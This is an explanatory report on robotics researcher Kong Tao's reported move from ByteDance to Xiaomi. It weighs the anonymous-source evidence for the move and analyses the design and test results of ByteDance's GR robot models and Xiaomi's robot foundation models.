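# Kong Tao's reported move from ByteDance to Xiaomi and what it changed in robot AI

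## What was reported about Kong Tao, and how well it is supported

Kong Tao is a Chinese robotics researcher who started the robotics team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and led it until June 2025. On 9 August 2026 the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that he was working at Xiaomi, which makes phones, household appliances and electric cars. The newspaper's unnamed sources said he had joined in the summer of 2025 and was running the team that develops Xiaomi's robot foundation model, a large model, trained on broad data, that engineers can adapt to many robots and tasks.

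If those dates are right, the reported move happened about a year before the news came out. By then Xiaomi had published three robot models and tested humanoid robots in its Beijing car factory, all in the first seven months of 2026. It is uncertain whether the hire contributed to those results, because neither Xiaomi nor ByteDance has publicly confirmed that Kong changed employers, and nearly all the coverage goes back to two reports with anonymous sources.

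### The two companies and the researcher

Kong received his doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in Beijing in July 2019, under Sun Fuchun, and went straight to ByteDance. The fullest account of his career is AI Technology Review's *ByteDance robot research No.1 Kong Tao leaves his job* (2025). Kong had won an international robot grasping contest in 2016, and by mid-2025 other researchers had cited his papers about 15,000 times. ByteDance did no robotics research when he arrived. He proposed a project, the company approved it quickly, and the team at first consisted of Kong and one intern. This story of how the project began comes from an article on ByteDance's own technology account on the messaging app WeChat. It flatters the company, but no other account contradicts it.

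The team had grown to more than 50 people by 2023, according to Song Hui's (宋, 2026) column *雷军挖走字节一员大将* (roughly, "Lei Jun poaches one of ByteDance's generals"; Lei is Xiaomi's founder). It built the GR series of robot models. In April 2025 ByteDance folded the laboratory that housed the team into Seed, its main AI research organisation. Kong left about two months later.

Xiaomi came to robotics through hardware, showing a four-legged robot in 2021 and a full-size humanoid, CyberOne, in 2022. Song describes the next four years as a silence, at least in public. During that time, Xiaomi set up a robotics subsidiary in April 2023, then moved it in June 2024 to the car factory in Yizhuang, in south-east Beijing, and shifted its focus to industrial work. Prominent people had moved between Xiaomi and ByteDance before. Shou Zi Chew, once Xiaomi's chief financial officer, left for ByteDance in March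 2021 and soon became chief executive of TikTok. Song's column presents Kong's reported move as the counterpart to Chew's, which makes a good story and has probably helped the report spread.

### What a robot foundation model does

The most relevant kind of robot foundation model here is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Xiaomi's first large release of this kind, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, came out in February 2026. *من الهواتف إلى الروبوتات.. شاومي تكشف عن نموذجها الثوري Robotics-0*, an article on the Arabic-language news site El Balad, describes how it works in some detail. The model has 4.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and two main parts. A vision-language model interprets the scene and the request, which may be as loose as "please fold the towel". A second network, the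 action expert, turns that interpretation into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the model outputs together instead of one step at a time.

Chunks help because a large model needs time to compute, and a robot that waited for it before every small movement would keep stopping and starting. Xiaomi separates computing from movement, so the robot keeps moving while the model computes what comes next. The model also receives the previous movement as an input, which keeps the motion from becoming shaky between chunks.

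A world model instead predicts how a scene will change, often as video, given an action or an instruction. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented Xiaomi's example in July. The system has 38 billion parameters and, according to TechNode's *xiaomi introduces xiaomi robotics u0 for embodied ai and robot generation* (2026), can generate a video of a robot carrying out a task from the instruction alone. It can also put a movement that a robot has already made into new surroundings without changing the motion. Engineers can use such output as extra training data, which robotics badly lacks.

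The shortage of data explains much of the spending by both of Kong's reported employers. A language model can learn from a large part of the public internet, but no comparable store of recorded robot movement exists. The usual remedy is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while the system records what the robot does. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, this is slow and expensive, and the recordings tend to repeat the same tasks in the same rooms. A Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) device, a hand-held gripper with a camera, removes the need for a robot. A person uses it to do the task themselves, such as clearing a table or sorting parts on a factory floor.

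In July, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) described a robot model for which Xiaomi had gathered more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. The first of two training stages, pre-training on broad data, used the hand-held recordings, which came from over 1,700 settings according to Xiaomi's project page (Xiaomi, 2026). Nobody could label that much by hand, so another AI model cut the recordings into short clips and described in words how the gripper and the objects changed in each. The robot model thus learned to produce the movement that leads to a described change. The second stage, post-training, fits a model to particular robots, instructions or tasks, and drew partly on over 7,200 hours that Xiaomi had recorded with robots in homes. It has to teach the model to control a robot arm, which does not move like a person holding a gripper, and to follow instructions such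 as "tidy the sofa", which don't describe where the cushions end up.

### From a rumoured start-up to Xiaomi

The first reports of Kong's departure, published by Chinese media on 25 June 2025, had him preparing to start his own company rather than joining Xiaomi. They said he had left ByteDance early that month. The next day, AI Technology Review reported the departure as fact but described possible investment from several institutions as a rumour. It added that several members of the robotics team had also resigned and that ByteDance was urgently looking for a successor.

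Later in 2025 The Wire China, a magazine specialising in Chinese business, listed Kong as the former head of ByteDance's robotics research, now working on an "undisclosed new venture". (It took Tao for the surname, because his papers give his name in Western order as Tao Kong.) The entry credits him with leading the work on GR-3, which ByteDance published in July 2025, so the entry dates from that month or later. By the dates that emerged in 2026, Kong was either about to join Xiaomi or already there when the entry appeared. The magazine did not know about the move and may just have repeated what was generally believed.

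No named start-up followed, and for about a year the press did not report where Kong was. On 7 August 2026 a WeChat account called Dachang Qingnian (大厂青年, roughly "young people at big tech firms") posted that Xiaomi had reorganised its robotics division and put Kong in charge of a new department. On 9 August the 21st Century Business Herald published its own story. The technology site IT Home carried the WeChat account's news the same day, and the story spread from there within hours.

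Most readers got the newspaper's story second-hand. The news site TMTPost relayed it on the evening of 9 August as *原字节跳动机器人一号位加入小米* ("ByteDance's former robotics number one joins Xiaomi"), crediting the newspaper's finance service, 21财经. DoNews' *小米机器人* page carried a one-line version. ITBear, a Chinese technology site, ran at least four near-identical headlines about Kong's move the same day, plus a separate article on the reorganisation, *小米机器人事业部迎新局* (2026). The news reached English-language readers on 10 August through TechNode, which cited IT Home.

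Only two reports that Kong went to Xiaomi, the WeChat post and the newspaper article, could count as original. TMTPost, DoNews, ITBear and TechNode added no sources of their own, so their coverage is not independent confirmation. The June 2025 coverage is separate evidence, but only that he left ByteDance.

### What each claim rests on

The best supported part of the story is that Kong works at Xiaomi. The newspaper and the WeChat account reported it two days apart, and neither report looks copied from the other, because the newspaper described scenes inside the robotics division and the WeChat account named a new department and two people whose teams went into it. They may still share sources, since probably few people know how the division works and are willing to talk about it. Even so, a mistake about something as basic as where a well-known researcher works would be surprising.

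The date of his move is less certain. "Summer 2025" comes from people whom the newspaper described only as familiar with the matter, and TechNode's English version said only that Kong joined "in 2025". If he left ByteDance in early June and reached Xiaomi before the end of August, he was a founder for less than three months, which is short but possible. He may have tried to raise money and changed his mind, or Xiaomi may have made an offer once it heard he was free. The start-up claim may also have been untrue but convenient for someone in June 2025. The reporting doesn't establish which explanation is right, and Kong has never publicly explained why he left.

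Song's column implies a later date for the move than the newspaper does. It opens by saying that Kong left ByteDance for Xiaomi five years after Chew went the other way, which would put the move in 2026. Song then describes Xiaomi's competition wins and model releases of June and July 2026 before writing that the company has now brought in Kong as well. According to the newspaper, he was already there for all of them. Readers of the column would conclude that Xiaomi made this progress before Kong arrived, while the newspaper's readers could credit him with it. TechNode could leave the season of his arrival out of a short news item without harm, but it matters a good deal in any argument about his influence.

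TMTPost relayed a report that Kong brought "quite a few" people who had worked at ByteDance with him to Xiaomi, but it gave no names or number. An AI Technology Review report from a year earlier partly supports this, describing several resignations from ByteDance's robotics team at about the time Kong left. The two accounts are independent and agree that a group left, though only TMTPost's places them at Xiaomi. This claim is easier to test than the others because researchers' papers can show their new employer.

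The newspaper also reported that Kong began by holding long one-to-one conversations with many of the division's staff to find out roughly where Xiaomi's team stood in the industry. This is plausible, and such details usually come from someone who was in one of the conversations, but like the rest of the newspaper's account, it relies on the memory of anonymous sources.

The claim that the foundation model team has a separate office comes from one informant, whom the newspaper described as close to Xiaomi's robotics business. This person called the team "very mysterious" and said that Kong does not have to show his face when Xiaomi's executives meet online. The same article says that some other robotics teams also have separate offices and that the whole division works under strict secrecy. Employees can see the name and size of their own department but not the names or staff of the others.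 This makes the informant's account weaker evidence that the team is privileged or has direct access to Xiaomi's leadership. TechNode wrote that the team "operates separately" within the robotics business, which an English reader could easily take to mean organisational independence, but the Chinese text describes where the team works.

That secrecy also affects how reliable the figure of about 200 employees is. The figure covers the whole robotics division, and none of the reports gives the size of Kong's team. The newspaper gave no source for it. If ordinary staff cannot see how many people other departments have, the number came either from someone senior or from someone guessing. It is good enough as an order of magnitude, but not precise enough to calculate what share of the division came from ByteDance, and the number of people who did is missing anyway.

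The weakest claim is that senior management said at a recent internal meeting that Kong's work had gone "far beyond expectations" (远超预期). ITBear attributed this to insiders, without naming the speaker or dating the meeting. Its article opens with material from IT Home's version of the WeChat post, so the phrase seems to have been rewritten at least twice before it reached ITBear's readers. Management would also be likely to praise a newly promoted manager in the week of a reorganisation, whatever the quality of the work.

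ITBear tied the praise to results in the car factory, which at least have a public source. At the World Robot Conference later in August, Xiang Diyun, the general manager of Xiaomi's robotics division, gave figures for a station where robots fit self-tapping nuts. unwire.hk's *小米二代人形機械人亮相 扭螺絲成功率達 98% 工廠實習 4 個月* (2026) reported that the robots' success rate rose from about 90 per cent in March to about 98 per cent in July, compared with about 99 per cent for people at the same station. These are Xiaomi's own figures, and they don't establish that Kong's team was responsible for the improvement, since redesigning the robot's hand or adjusting the station could also have raised the success rate.

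### Two job titles

The August reports gave Kong two different positions. The newspaper reported that he was head of the robot foundation model team, while the WeChat account said he was head of a new Embodied Intelligence and Applications Department (具身智能与应用部). "Embodied intelligence" is the usual Chinese term for AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. ITBear wrote that the new department took in a VLA team under Chen Long and a robot embodiment department under Cai Rui. Song's column describes the same arrangement and dates it to early August, without giving a source.

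The titles are compatible. Kong most likely ran the foundation model team from some point after his arrival and took over the larger department in early August 2026, in which case the newspaper was describing the job he had held for most of the year. ITBear's article fits this, since it reports that he worked on foundation models from the time he joined and took over the department afterwards. He may well hold both posts, but no report states how they relate, for instance whether the foundation model team is now part of the new department.

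If the reorganisation moved Chen Long's VLA team under Kong only in August 2026, then before that Xiaomi had a VLA team that did not report to him, alongside a foundation model team that did. The newspaper's sources described this kind of overlap. They said the division works on robot bodies, on the software for movement and planning (its "cerebellum" and "brain", in the Chinese shorthand) and on a robot operating system, and that several departments may explore the same direction at once, giving world models as an example. A model that Xiaomi released before August 2026 therefore need not have come from Kong's team, even if it was the kind of model his team existed to build.

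The department also sits below the top of the division. Xiang Diyun was still the division's general manager when unwire.hk reported on the conference on 21 August, two weeks after the WeChat post. Kong appears to run a large part of Xiaomi's robotics, though some August headlines put him in charge of all or nearly all of it. The reports do not make clear whether he answers to Xiang or to someone higher.

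### Silence since August

Song wrote in the 12 August column that neither Xiaomi nor ByteDance had responded officially. As of early December 2026, there was still no known public confirmation or denial from Kong or either company, and no known public appearance by him in a Xiaomi role.

Xiaomi had several occasions to mention Kong publicly. On an earnings call in August, Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, named the robot's hardware and the embodied foundation model as the company's two technical priorities for robots. Kong reportedly leads work on the model, but the account of the call in United Daily News's (聯合新聞網) *小米二代人形機器人首亮相 自由度增至66個、手部更靈巧* (2026) does not mention Kong. On 2 November, Xiaomi received a prize at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen for a project on foundation models for general robot manipulation. The project closely matches Kong's reported job, but Xiang presented it,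 according to IT Home's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 具身基座模型在小米青年公寓启动“试运营”* (2026). The July papers by Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues both list Xiang as an author, but neither lists Kong.

Kong's absence from the public record has two possible explanations. Xiaomi may be keeping him out of sight on purpose, as the informant's remark about the online meetings suggests, or he may have played a smaller part in the work Xiaomi has shown so far than the August reports led people to think. Because Xiaomi is so secretive, the record would be blank in either case. Xiaomi has not denied the reports, which is weak evidence that they are true. As a listed company, it could easily have corrected a false story about who runs one of its most closely watched projects. But companies often don't comment on reports about staff, and one that hides its robotics departments from each other has more reason than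 most to stay silent.

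## The robot models Kong's team built at ByteDance

Much more is public about Kong's six years at ByteDance than about his reported year at Xiaomi. Between November 2023 and July 2025, his team published three generations of a robot model, GR-1, GR-2 and GR-3, and two studies on turning existing vision-language models into robot controllers. Song's column on the reported move cites one result from this work, GR-2's average success rate of 97.7 per cent on more than 100 tasks. The figure is accurate, but it comes from the easiest setting in which the team tested GR-2, and the team dropped the method behind it in its next model.

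### GR-1: predicting video before moving

GR-1, from December 2023, was meant to make up for the shortage of robot recordings with video of people using their hands, which is plentiful. In *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation*, Wu, Jing and colleagues (2023) noted that a recording of a robot at work is itself a video, with movements attached. A model that can predict the next frames after "open the drawer" must have learned something about how hands approach handles and how drawers slide. The researchers hoped that this knowledge would carry over from human hands to a robot arm.

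GR-1 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of items and predicts what is missing. The team pre-trained it on 800,000 three-second clips from Ego4D, a public collection of video filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Each step of the sequence held a description of the video, one frame, and an empty slot for the frame a third of a second later. The team then trained the same network further on robot recordings, where each step also held the gripper's position, whether it was open, and a second empty slot for the robot's next movement. GR-1 filled both slots together, predicting what the scene would soon look like and how the arm should move. Training minimized the sum of the errors in the arm movement, the gripper command and the predicted image.

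The model was small even for its time, with 195 million parameters. Training adjusted only 46 million of them, because the text and image encoders were already trained and stayed fixed.

Most of the evidence comes from CALVIN, a public simulation with 34 tasks for a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and coloured blocks. The robot gets five instructions in a row, and the sequence ends at the first failure. Over 1,000 such sequences, GR-1 completed the first task 94.9 per cent of the time and all five 73.1 per cent of the time. The best of four other methods completed the first task 88.9 per cent of the time and all five 38.3 per cent.

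Two harder versions of the test matter more for a robot that has to work outside the laboratory. In the first, the team trained GR-1 on three of CALVIN's four desks and tested it on the fourth, which has a different colour and layout. GR-1 completed the first task in 85.4 per cent of sequences, compared with 53.3 per cent for the best rival. In the second, which used a tenth of the robot data, or 66 demonstrations per task, the rates were 77.8 and 66.8 per cent. With this smaller dataset, GR-1 could usually complete a single task but finished all five in only 13.9 per cent of sequences.

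The team also trained versions of GR-1 without the video components, so readers can check how much the central idea contributed. The table gives the average number of tasks completed out of five.

| CALVIN test | Best rival | GR-1 with no video | GR-1 with video prediction but no pre-training | Full GR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All robot data | 3.06 | 3.33 | 3.82 | 4.21 |
| Unseen scene | 0.93 | 2.40 | 2.65 | 3.06 |
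| A tenth of the robot data | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 2.00 |

Video training accounted for all of GR-1's lead when robot data was scarce, and about three quarters of it when all the data was used. In the unseen scene, it explained less than a third of the lead, because the version without any video training was also far ahead of the rivals. Wu and colleagues credit video pre-training for GR-1's success in that scene, but their own comparison only partly supports this. The ready-made image encoder probably contributed more, since the nearest rival used a similar transformer with a different encoder.

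The team recorded 1,775 demonstrations of a real arm moving an aubergine, a broccoli and a pepper between a plate and a desk. GR-1 succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts with these three objects and in 73 per cent with other examples of the same vegetables. With a tomato and a peach, which were not in the robot data, it succeeded in 30 per cent, and it sometimes confused the peach with the similarly coloured pepper. The best rival scored 27 per cent on the original three objects and 10 per cent on the tomato and peach. In a separate real-robot test, a version that learned to predict video without pre-training on video did worse than one that did not predict video at all. The large collection of human video therefore seems to have been necessary for the method to work outside simulation.

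### GR-2 and the 97.7 per cent

Cheang, Chen and colleagues (October 2024) applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *GR-2*, pre-training on 38 million video clips instead of 800,000. The clips came from public collections of cooking, instructional and everyday video, as well as some public robot recordings. The researchers filtered them for visible hands and rewrote the captions. GR-2 also handled images differently, using a separate network to first convert each frame into codes from a fixed vocabulary. This made predicting a frame much like predicting the next words of a text.

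After further training on robot data, GR-2 output the next frame for each camera and an action chunk, which is a whole path for the gripper. The chunk came from a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates the path from a random draw and the model's representation of the scene. The team found that whole paths were necessary for smooth movement in real time.

Such a path describes where the gripper should go but not how the arm's joints should turn to get it there. A separate control program smoothed the path, worked out joint movements that avoided collisions, and sent commands to the arm 200 times a second. Some of the robot's performance therefore comes from conventional control engineering, which did not contribute to GR-1's results in this form.

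The team found that GR-2's predicted videos closely matched what the robot went on to do. Cheang and colleagues concluded that the model in effect generates movements to replay its own predicted video, and that better video prediction should lead to better movement. In line with this, when they trained four versions with 30 million to 719 million adjustable parameters, the larger ones predicted video more accurately and completed more real tasks.

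The 97.7 per cent success rate comes from 105 tabletop tasks involving picking, placing, capping, uncapping, opening, closing, pressing and pouring. People had steered the robot through about 40,000 demonstrations of these tasks, roughly 400 for each. The test scenes looked like the training scenes. Success rates were much lower when the team changed the scene or cut the number of demonstrations.

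| Test setting | Demonstrations per task | GR-2 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes like those in training | about 400 | 97.7% |
| Scenes like those in training | about 50 | 73.9% |
| Two new tablecloths | about 400 | 71.4% |
| Two unfamiliar kitchens | about 400 | 71.7% |
| Objects absent from the robot data | about 400 | 55.8% |

Adding a tablecloth raised GR-2's failure rate from about one in 43 to more than one in four. Its success rates in new surroundings were still about double GR-1's. The team raised the success rate in the kitchens to 87.0 per cent by altering its training recordings, using image and video generators to add objects and swap backgrounds while keeping the robot's motion the same. Xiaomi's U0 model can make similar changes. GR-2 still had the most trouble with new objects, either failing to grip unfamiliar shapes or picking up the wrong thing.

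The paper's introduction also presents GR-2 as efficient, able to learn over 100 tasks from about 50 demonstrations each. At 50 demonstrations per task, the robot failed about a quarter of the time, so the headline success rate does not apply.

Cheang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts behind these percentages, so their precision is unknown. The team must have tried at least some of the 105 tasks more than once, because one attempt at each could not produce 97.7 per cent (102 successes would give 97.1 and 103 would give 98.1).

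The test closest to factory work was bin picking, in which the robot empties one basket into another. The team trained GR-2 on about 94,000 recordings with 55 objects and tested it on those and 67 new ones, including transparent and reflective items. GR-2 succeeded 79.0 per cent of the time on average, against 33.3 per cent for GR-1, and did about as well with new objects and overfull baskets as with familiar objects. Its success rate with new objects was higher than the 55.8 per cent in the tabletop test, but bin picking was easier in one respect, because the only instruction was to move any object and the robot could not pick the wrong one.

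On CALVIN, GR-2 completed an average of 4.64 tasks out of five, up from GR-1's 4.21. That left little room for improvement on the benchmark, at least when the model was tested on a desk it had trained on.

### RoboFlamingo and RoboVLMs

The same group had been working on another approach, building on vision-language models, since before GR-1 came out. A video model has to learn what words mean mostly from captions, whereas a vision-language model can already recognize a fork and tell which of two boxes is larger, so it only needs a way to control the robot.

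*Vision-Language Foundation Models as Effective Robot Imitators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented RoboFlamingo, a simple way to use a vision-language model for robot control. The team fine-tuned the open model OpenFlamingo on robot demonstrations, which needed only a single server with graphics processors. RoboFlamingo beat earlier methods on the CALVIN benchmark, but the team had too little real-robot data to try it outside simulation. GR-2 later outperformed it on CALVIN, so by the group's own measurements, its video models were still ahead at the end of 2024.

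RoboVLMs, from December 2024, was a broader comparison. In *What Matters in Building Vision-Language-Action Models for Generalist Robots*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight vision-language models as starting points for robot models, compared ways of attaching the part that outputs movement, and examined when data from other robots helps. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) sums up the main lessons as the need for strong vision-language representations, a good way to use past images, and data from the robot's own setting.

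The ranking of the eight starting models is less certain. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a later, similar comparison, criticises RoboVLMs for not implementing the models consistently. If so, some of the differences between the models may come from how the researchers connected each one to the robot. This does little to weaken the general case for starting from a vision-language model, which the team did next.

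### How GR-3 produces a movement

ByteDance published GR-3 on 22 July 2025, several weeks after Kong left. According to the *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025), the model has 4 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the standard GR-2. Most of them belong to Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A second network, the action generator, turns Qwen2.5-VL's output into an action chunk. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also uses a second network for this step. Unlike GR-2, GR-3 does not predict video.

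The action generator uses flow matching, a method also used to generate images, video, speech and proteins. It deals with a common problem in learning from demonstrations, which is that people do the same task in different ways. For example, if a cup stands between the gripper and a plate, people might steer left around it in half of the recordings and right in the other half. A model trained to minimise its average error will aim between the two paths, straight at the cup.

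Flow matching instead starts from random numbers and shifts them, in several steps, towards a movement that someone might have made. The network learns this shift. The *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) calls it a velocity field, a rule that gives a direction and a speed for every point along the way.

A single number is enough to show how it works. Say that the correct movement in one recording is 0.8, on some scale for how far the gripper goes to the right. Training then runs as follows:

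1. Draw a random starting number ε, here −0.2, and a random time τ between 0 and 1, here 0.4.
2. Mix the start and the correct movement *a* in proportion to the time, using (1 − τ)ε + τ*a*. This gives 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2.
3. Give the network the 0.2, the time, the images and the instruction, and ask for the velocity. The right answer is *a* − ε, which is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0.
4. Penalise the square of the network's error and repeat with other recordings, starts and times.

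When the robot is running, nobody knows the correct movement, so GR-3 draws a new random number and takes five steps, each 0.2 times the velocity that the network outputs. From −0.2 with a velocity of 1.0, the number goes to 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. From 1.3 the velocity would be −0.5, and the number would fall to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. The cup example has two good answers, so some starting numbers end up on the left, others on the right, and almost none in the middle. A real action chunk contains many numbers that change together. The network estimates the velocity again at every step, so the path usually bends.

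Before GR-3, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence had already joined a vision-language model to a flow-matching action generator in *π0* (2024). ByteDance compared GR-3 with π0 in its tests. GR-3 was new mainly in how the team trained it.

The team recorded 286 hours of robot data by teleoperation for three groups of tasks. A scheduling program set the objects, background and action for each recording to keep the data varied. The team mixed these recordings with captioned images and questions about pictures from the web, and used the web data to train only the vision-language part of the model. They also recorded people doing tasks by hand while a virtual reality headset tracked them. This produced about 450 demonstrations an hour, compared with 250 by teleoperation.

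The team also tried to make GR-3 rely on the instruction. When a table has only one cup on it, a model can often infer the task from the image without using the words. The team therefore trained GR-3 to output whether its task was under way, finished or impossible, and sometimes replaced the real instruction during training with an impossible one, such as moving a knife when there was none on the table. Versions of GR-3 without this feature followed instructions less well.

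### GR-3 against π0

For the comparison, ByteDance fine-tuned π0 on the same robot recordings, following the instructions in Physical Intelligence's public code. Both models ran ByteMini, a wheeled two-armed robot that ByteDance had designed. These are the main results for which the report or its announcement gives figures for both models:

| Test | π0 | GR-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, new kinds of instruction | 40% | 77.1% |
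| Pick and place, new objects | 40% | 57.8% |
| Table clearing, one instruction at a time | 53.8% | 97.5% |

The new instructions in the pick-and-place test included requests for the largest object, the animal with tentacles and the cola next to the Sprite. On familiar objects and plain instructions, GR-3 reached 96.3 per cent. ByteDance Seed's *GR-3 Released* (2025) reports 861 pick-and-place attempts with 99 objects, and thousands of experiments overall.

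The 861 attempts are split across several models and settings, so each percentage is based on far fewer. GR-3's 57.8 per cent success rate on 45 new objects matches 26 successes in 45 attempts, and π0's 40 per cent matches 18. The rates for new instructions match 27 successes in 35 attempts for GR-3 and 14 for π0. One attempt per object or instruction would also give a total of exactly 861, if that total includes the later tests with human demonstrations. If these counts are right, GR-3's lead with new instructions is hard to attribute to luck, but chance could partly explain its lead of only eight successes with new objects.

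Most of GR-3's advantage here came from the web data. When the team trained it without that data, its success rate fell by 42.8 percentage points to about 34 per cent on new instructions, and by 33.4 points to about 24 per cent on new objects. Both results were worse than those of π0, which had learned from recordings of many different robots before ByteDance fine-tuned it. The comparison is therefore good evidence for mixing in web data, but much weaker evidence that GR-3 was the better design. Physical Intelligence had also published a newer model, π0.5, in April 2025, which already used a similar mixture. The *GR-3 Technical Report* discusses π0.5 but includes no test of GR-3 against it.

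Ten human demonstrations for each of the 45 new objects, about half an hour of recordings in total, raised GR-3's success rate from 57.8 to 86.7 per cent without noticeably reducing its performance on familiar objects. This may be the most useful result in the report for a company that wants to add new products or parts to a robot's work, although it only covers picking things up and putting them in a container.

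Table clearing was a longer job. The robot had to pack leftover food, put the cutlery and dishes in a box and throw away the rubbish, moving along the table as it went. When told only to clean up, GR-3 completed more than 95 per cent of the steps on average, and π0 could do the job too. The large gap between the two models in the results table appeared when the team gave specific instructions one at a time. π0 mixed up forks and spoons, and tended to put objects where they had gone in the training recordings even when told to put them elsewhere.

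One of the six groups of instructions consisted of impossible requests, and the robot passed if it touched nothing for ten seconds. GR-3 had been trained to handle such requests, while the report describes no such training for π0. That was somewhat unfair to π0, but if the six groups count equally, it can explain at most 17 points of the 44-point gap between the two models.

In the third task the robot put a shirt on a hanger and hung it on a rack. GR-3 scored 86.7 per cent with familiar clothes laid out neatly, 83.9 per cent when they were rotated or crumpled, and 75.8 per cent with four new garments. Two of these had short sleeves, which none of the training clothes had. GR-3 beat π0 in all three settings.

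These scores measure average progress through four stages, not success rates. If seven shirts out of ten reached the rack and the other three attempts stopped halfway, the score would be 85 per cent. Both models had the most trouble at the halfway point, because the robot had to pull out the left side of the collar while holding the hanger. GR-3 therefore probably hung up well below 86.7 per cent of the shirts.

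The team acknowledged that because GR-3 copies what people did, it can get stuck when something happens that its training recordings don't cover, such as an object slipping. The team planned to add reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. ByteDance published a system of that kind, GR-RL, in December 2025.

### How far the record goes

All the real-robot results come from ByteDance's own tests. Its staff chose the tasks, prepared the rival models and judged the attempts. This was normal in robotics at the time, and the papers report many failures, but a team generally has more practice getting good results from its own model than from a competitor's. GR-1 and GR-2 also have results on CALVIN, a public benchmark. The GR-3 report includes no CALVIN result, and the team did not test GR-3 against GR-2 on a real robot.

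These papers therefore don't show whether GR-3's approach was better than GR-2's or just different. GR-2's score of 55.8 per cent with new objects is close to GR-3's 57.8 per cent, but the robots, objects and instructions were all different. Other researchers have not settled the question since. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* cites a comparison which found that models that predict video cope better than VLA models with changes in lighting and layout, but are slower and still vulnerable to geometric shifts.

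The team had shown that one training recipe could handle many tasks, but not that one trained model could run many robots, which is part of what people expect from a robot foundation model. The papers also contain little about moving a model from one robot to another. GR-1 ran on one type of arm, GR-2 on that arm's successor and GR-3 on ByteMini. GR-3 even appears to have been trained separately for each of its three groups of tasks, with two versions for table clearing.

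Kong's name is on all five papers. He is the last author of GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher, and a corresponding author of GR-1, GR-2 and RoboVLMs. GR-2 lists its authors alphabetically, but it also credits Kong with work on model and training, data, and writing. GR-3 lists him as "Team Lead" with Hang Li, a co-author of every GR paper, and does not list Kong under any of the technical headings.

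The GR-3 report lists Hongtao Wu, joint first author of GR-1, as a contributor to architecture, training, evaluation and writing, and as its only contact. Kong had left by then, which may be why he isn't listed as a contact. According to the record, he did hands-on work on GR-2 and had a leading role in the whole series, but much of the detailed knowledge of how to build GR-3 belonged to the people who worked for him.

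## The case that Kong's team made the difference at Xiaomi

The case for Kong's influence starts with timing. Xiaomi showed its first robot in 2021 but published no VLA model until February 2026, about half a year after he reportedly arrived. More work followed quickly, and the Xiaomi Robotics research site lists four releases: Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a set of tools for adapting it to new tasks, and two larger projects from July, U0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Kong had spent six years at ByteDance building models of this kind. On this reading, Xiaomi already had robots and money but lacked someone who knew how to build the model.

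The technical details of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 slightly strengthen the case that Kong arrived in time to influence it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes two of its main training techniques from papers that other groups published in December 2025. Xiaomi's researchers may have heard of the techniques earlier, but they probably developed the released version in the autumn and winter, when Kong was reportedly already at Xiaomi.

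The work also grew in scale. For the February model, Xiaomi recorded 738 hours of robot data, all on two tasks. Five months later it had about ten times as much, plus the large UMI collection behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1. A new leader with bigger ambitions could explain that jump, but so could a bigger budget. The papers are better evidence than the timing because they list who did the work and how.

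### Who moved

The table shows which names on Xiaomi's three papers also appear on the GR, RoboFlamingo or RoboVLMs papers from Kong's time at ByteDance.

| Xiaomi paper | Names listed | Names shared with the ByteDance papers |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (February 2026) | 23 | Dong Wang (RoboVLMs) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 (July 2026) | 24 | Xinghang Li (RoboFlamingo, GR-1, RoboVLMs), Huaping Liu (RoboFlamingo, RoboVLMs), Wanli Peng (GR-3) |
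| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July 2026) | 33 | Peiyan Li (RoboVLMs), Wanli Peng (GR-3) |

Dong Wang is a common name and nothing else connects the two entries, so the February paper has no reliable overlap with Kong's old group, though the July papers have some.

The most prominent shared name is Xinghang Li, first author of RoboFlamingo and RoboVLMs and project lead of U0, Xiaomi's world model for generating robot training data. This is almost certainly one person, since Huaping Liu is a co-author on all three. It is less clear that Li came to Xiaomi because of Kong. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2022 paper by Li with Huaping Liu and Fuchun Sun, Kong's doctoral supervisor at Tsinghua, so the three had a university connection before RoboFlamingo. U0 starts from EMU3.5, an open model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in October 2025, and a Xinghang Li is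 also listed as an author of EMU3.5. If that is the same person, Li probably joined Xiaomi after working on EMU3.5 rather than straight from ByteDance.

U0's contributor list marks only Huaping Liu as an external contributor, which implies that Xinghang Li and Wanli Peng worked at Xiaomi. Peng is the best candidate for a direct move from ByteDance to Xiaomi. The GR-3 report lists that name under "Robot System" in July 2025, and a year later it appears under deployment and experiments for U0 and among the core contributors to Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The similar jobs suggest that this is the same person, but no shared co-author confirms it, whereas one does for Xinghang Li.

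Peiyan Li's case shows that a name on both groups' papers does not prove a change of job. Li wrote at least two papers with Kong besides RoboVLMs and is a core contributor to Xiaomi-Robotics-1. That paper carries only Xiaomi's name and does not mark which contributors, if any, work elsewhere. But *SpatialVAM*, an April 2026 robot-control paper with Li as first author, lists seven institutions, none of them Xiaomi. Its authors also include Xin Xiao, whom GR-3 credits with model architecture and who is on none of Xiaomi's three papers. Researchers from the old and new groups evidently still write papers together, wherever they work.

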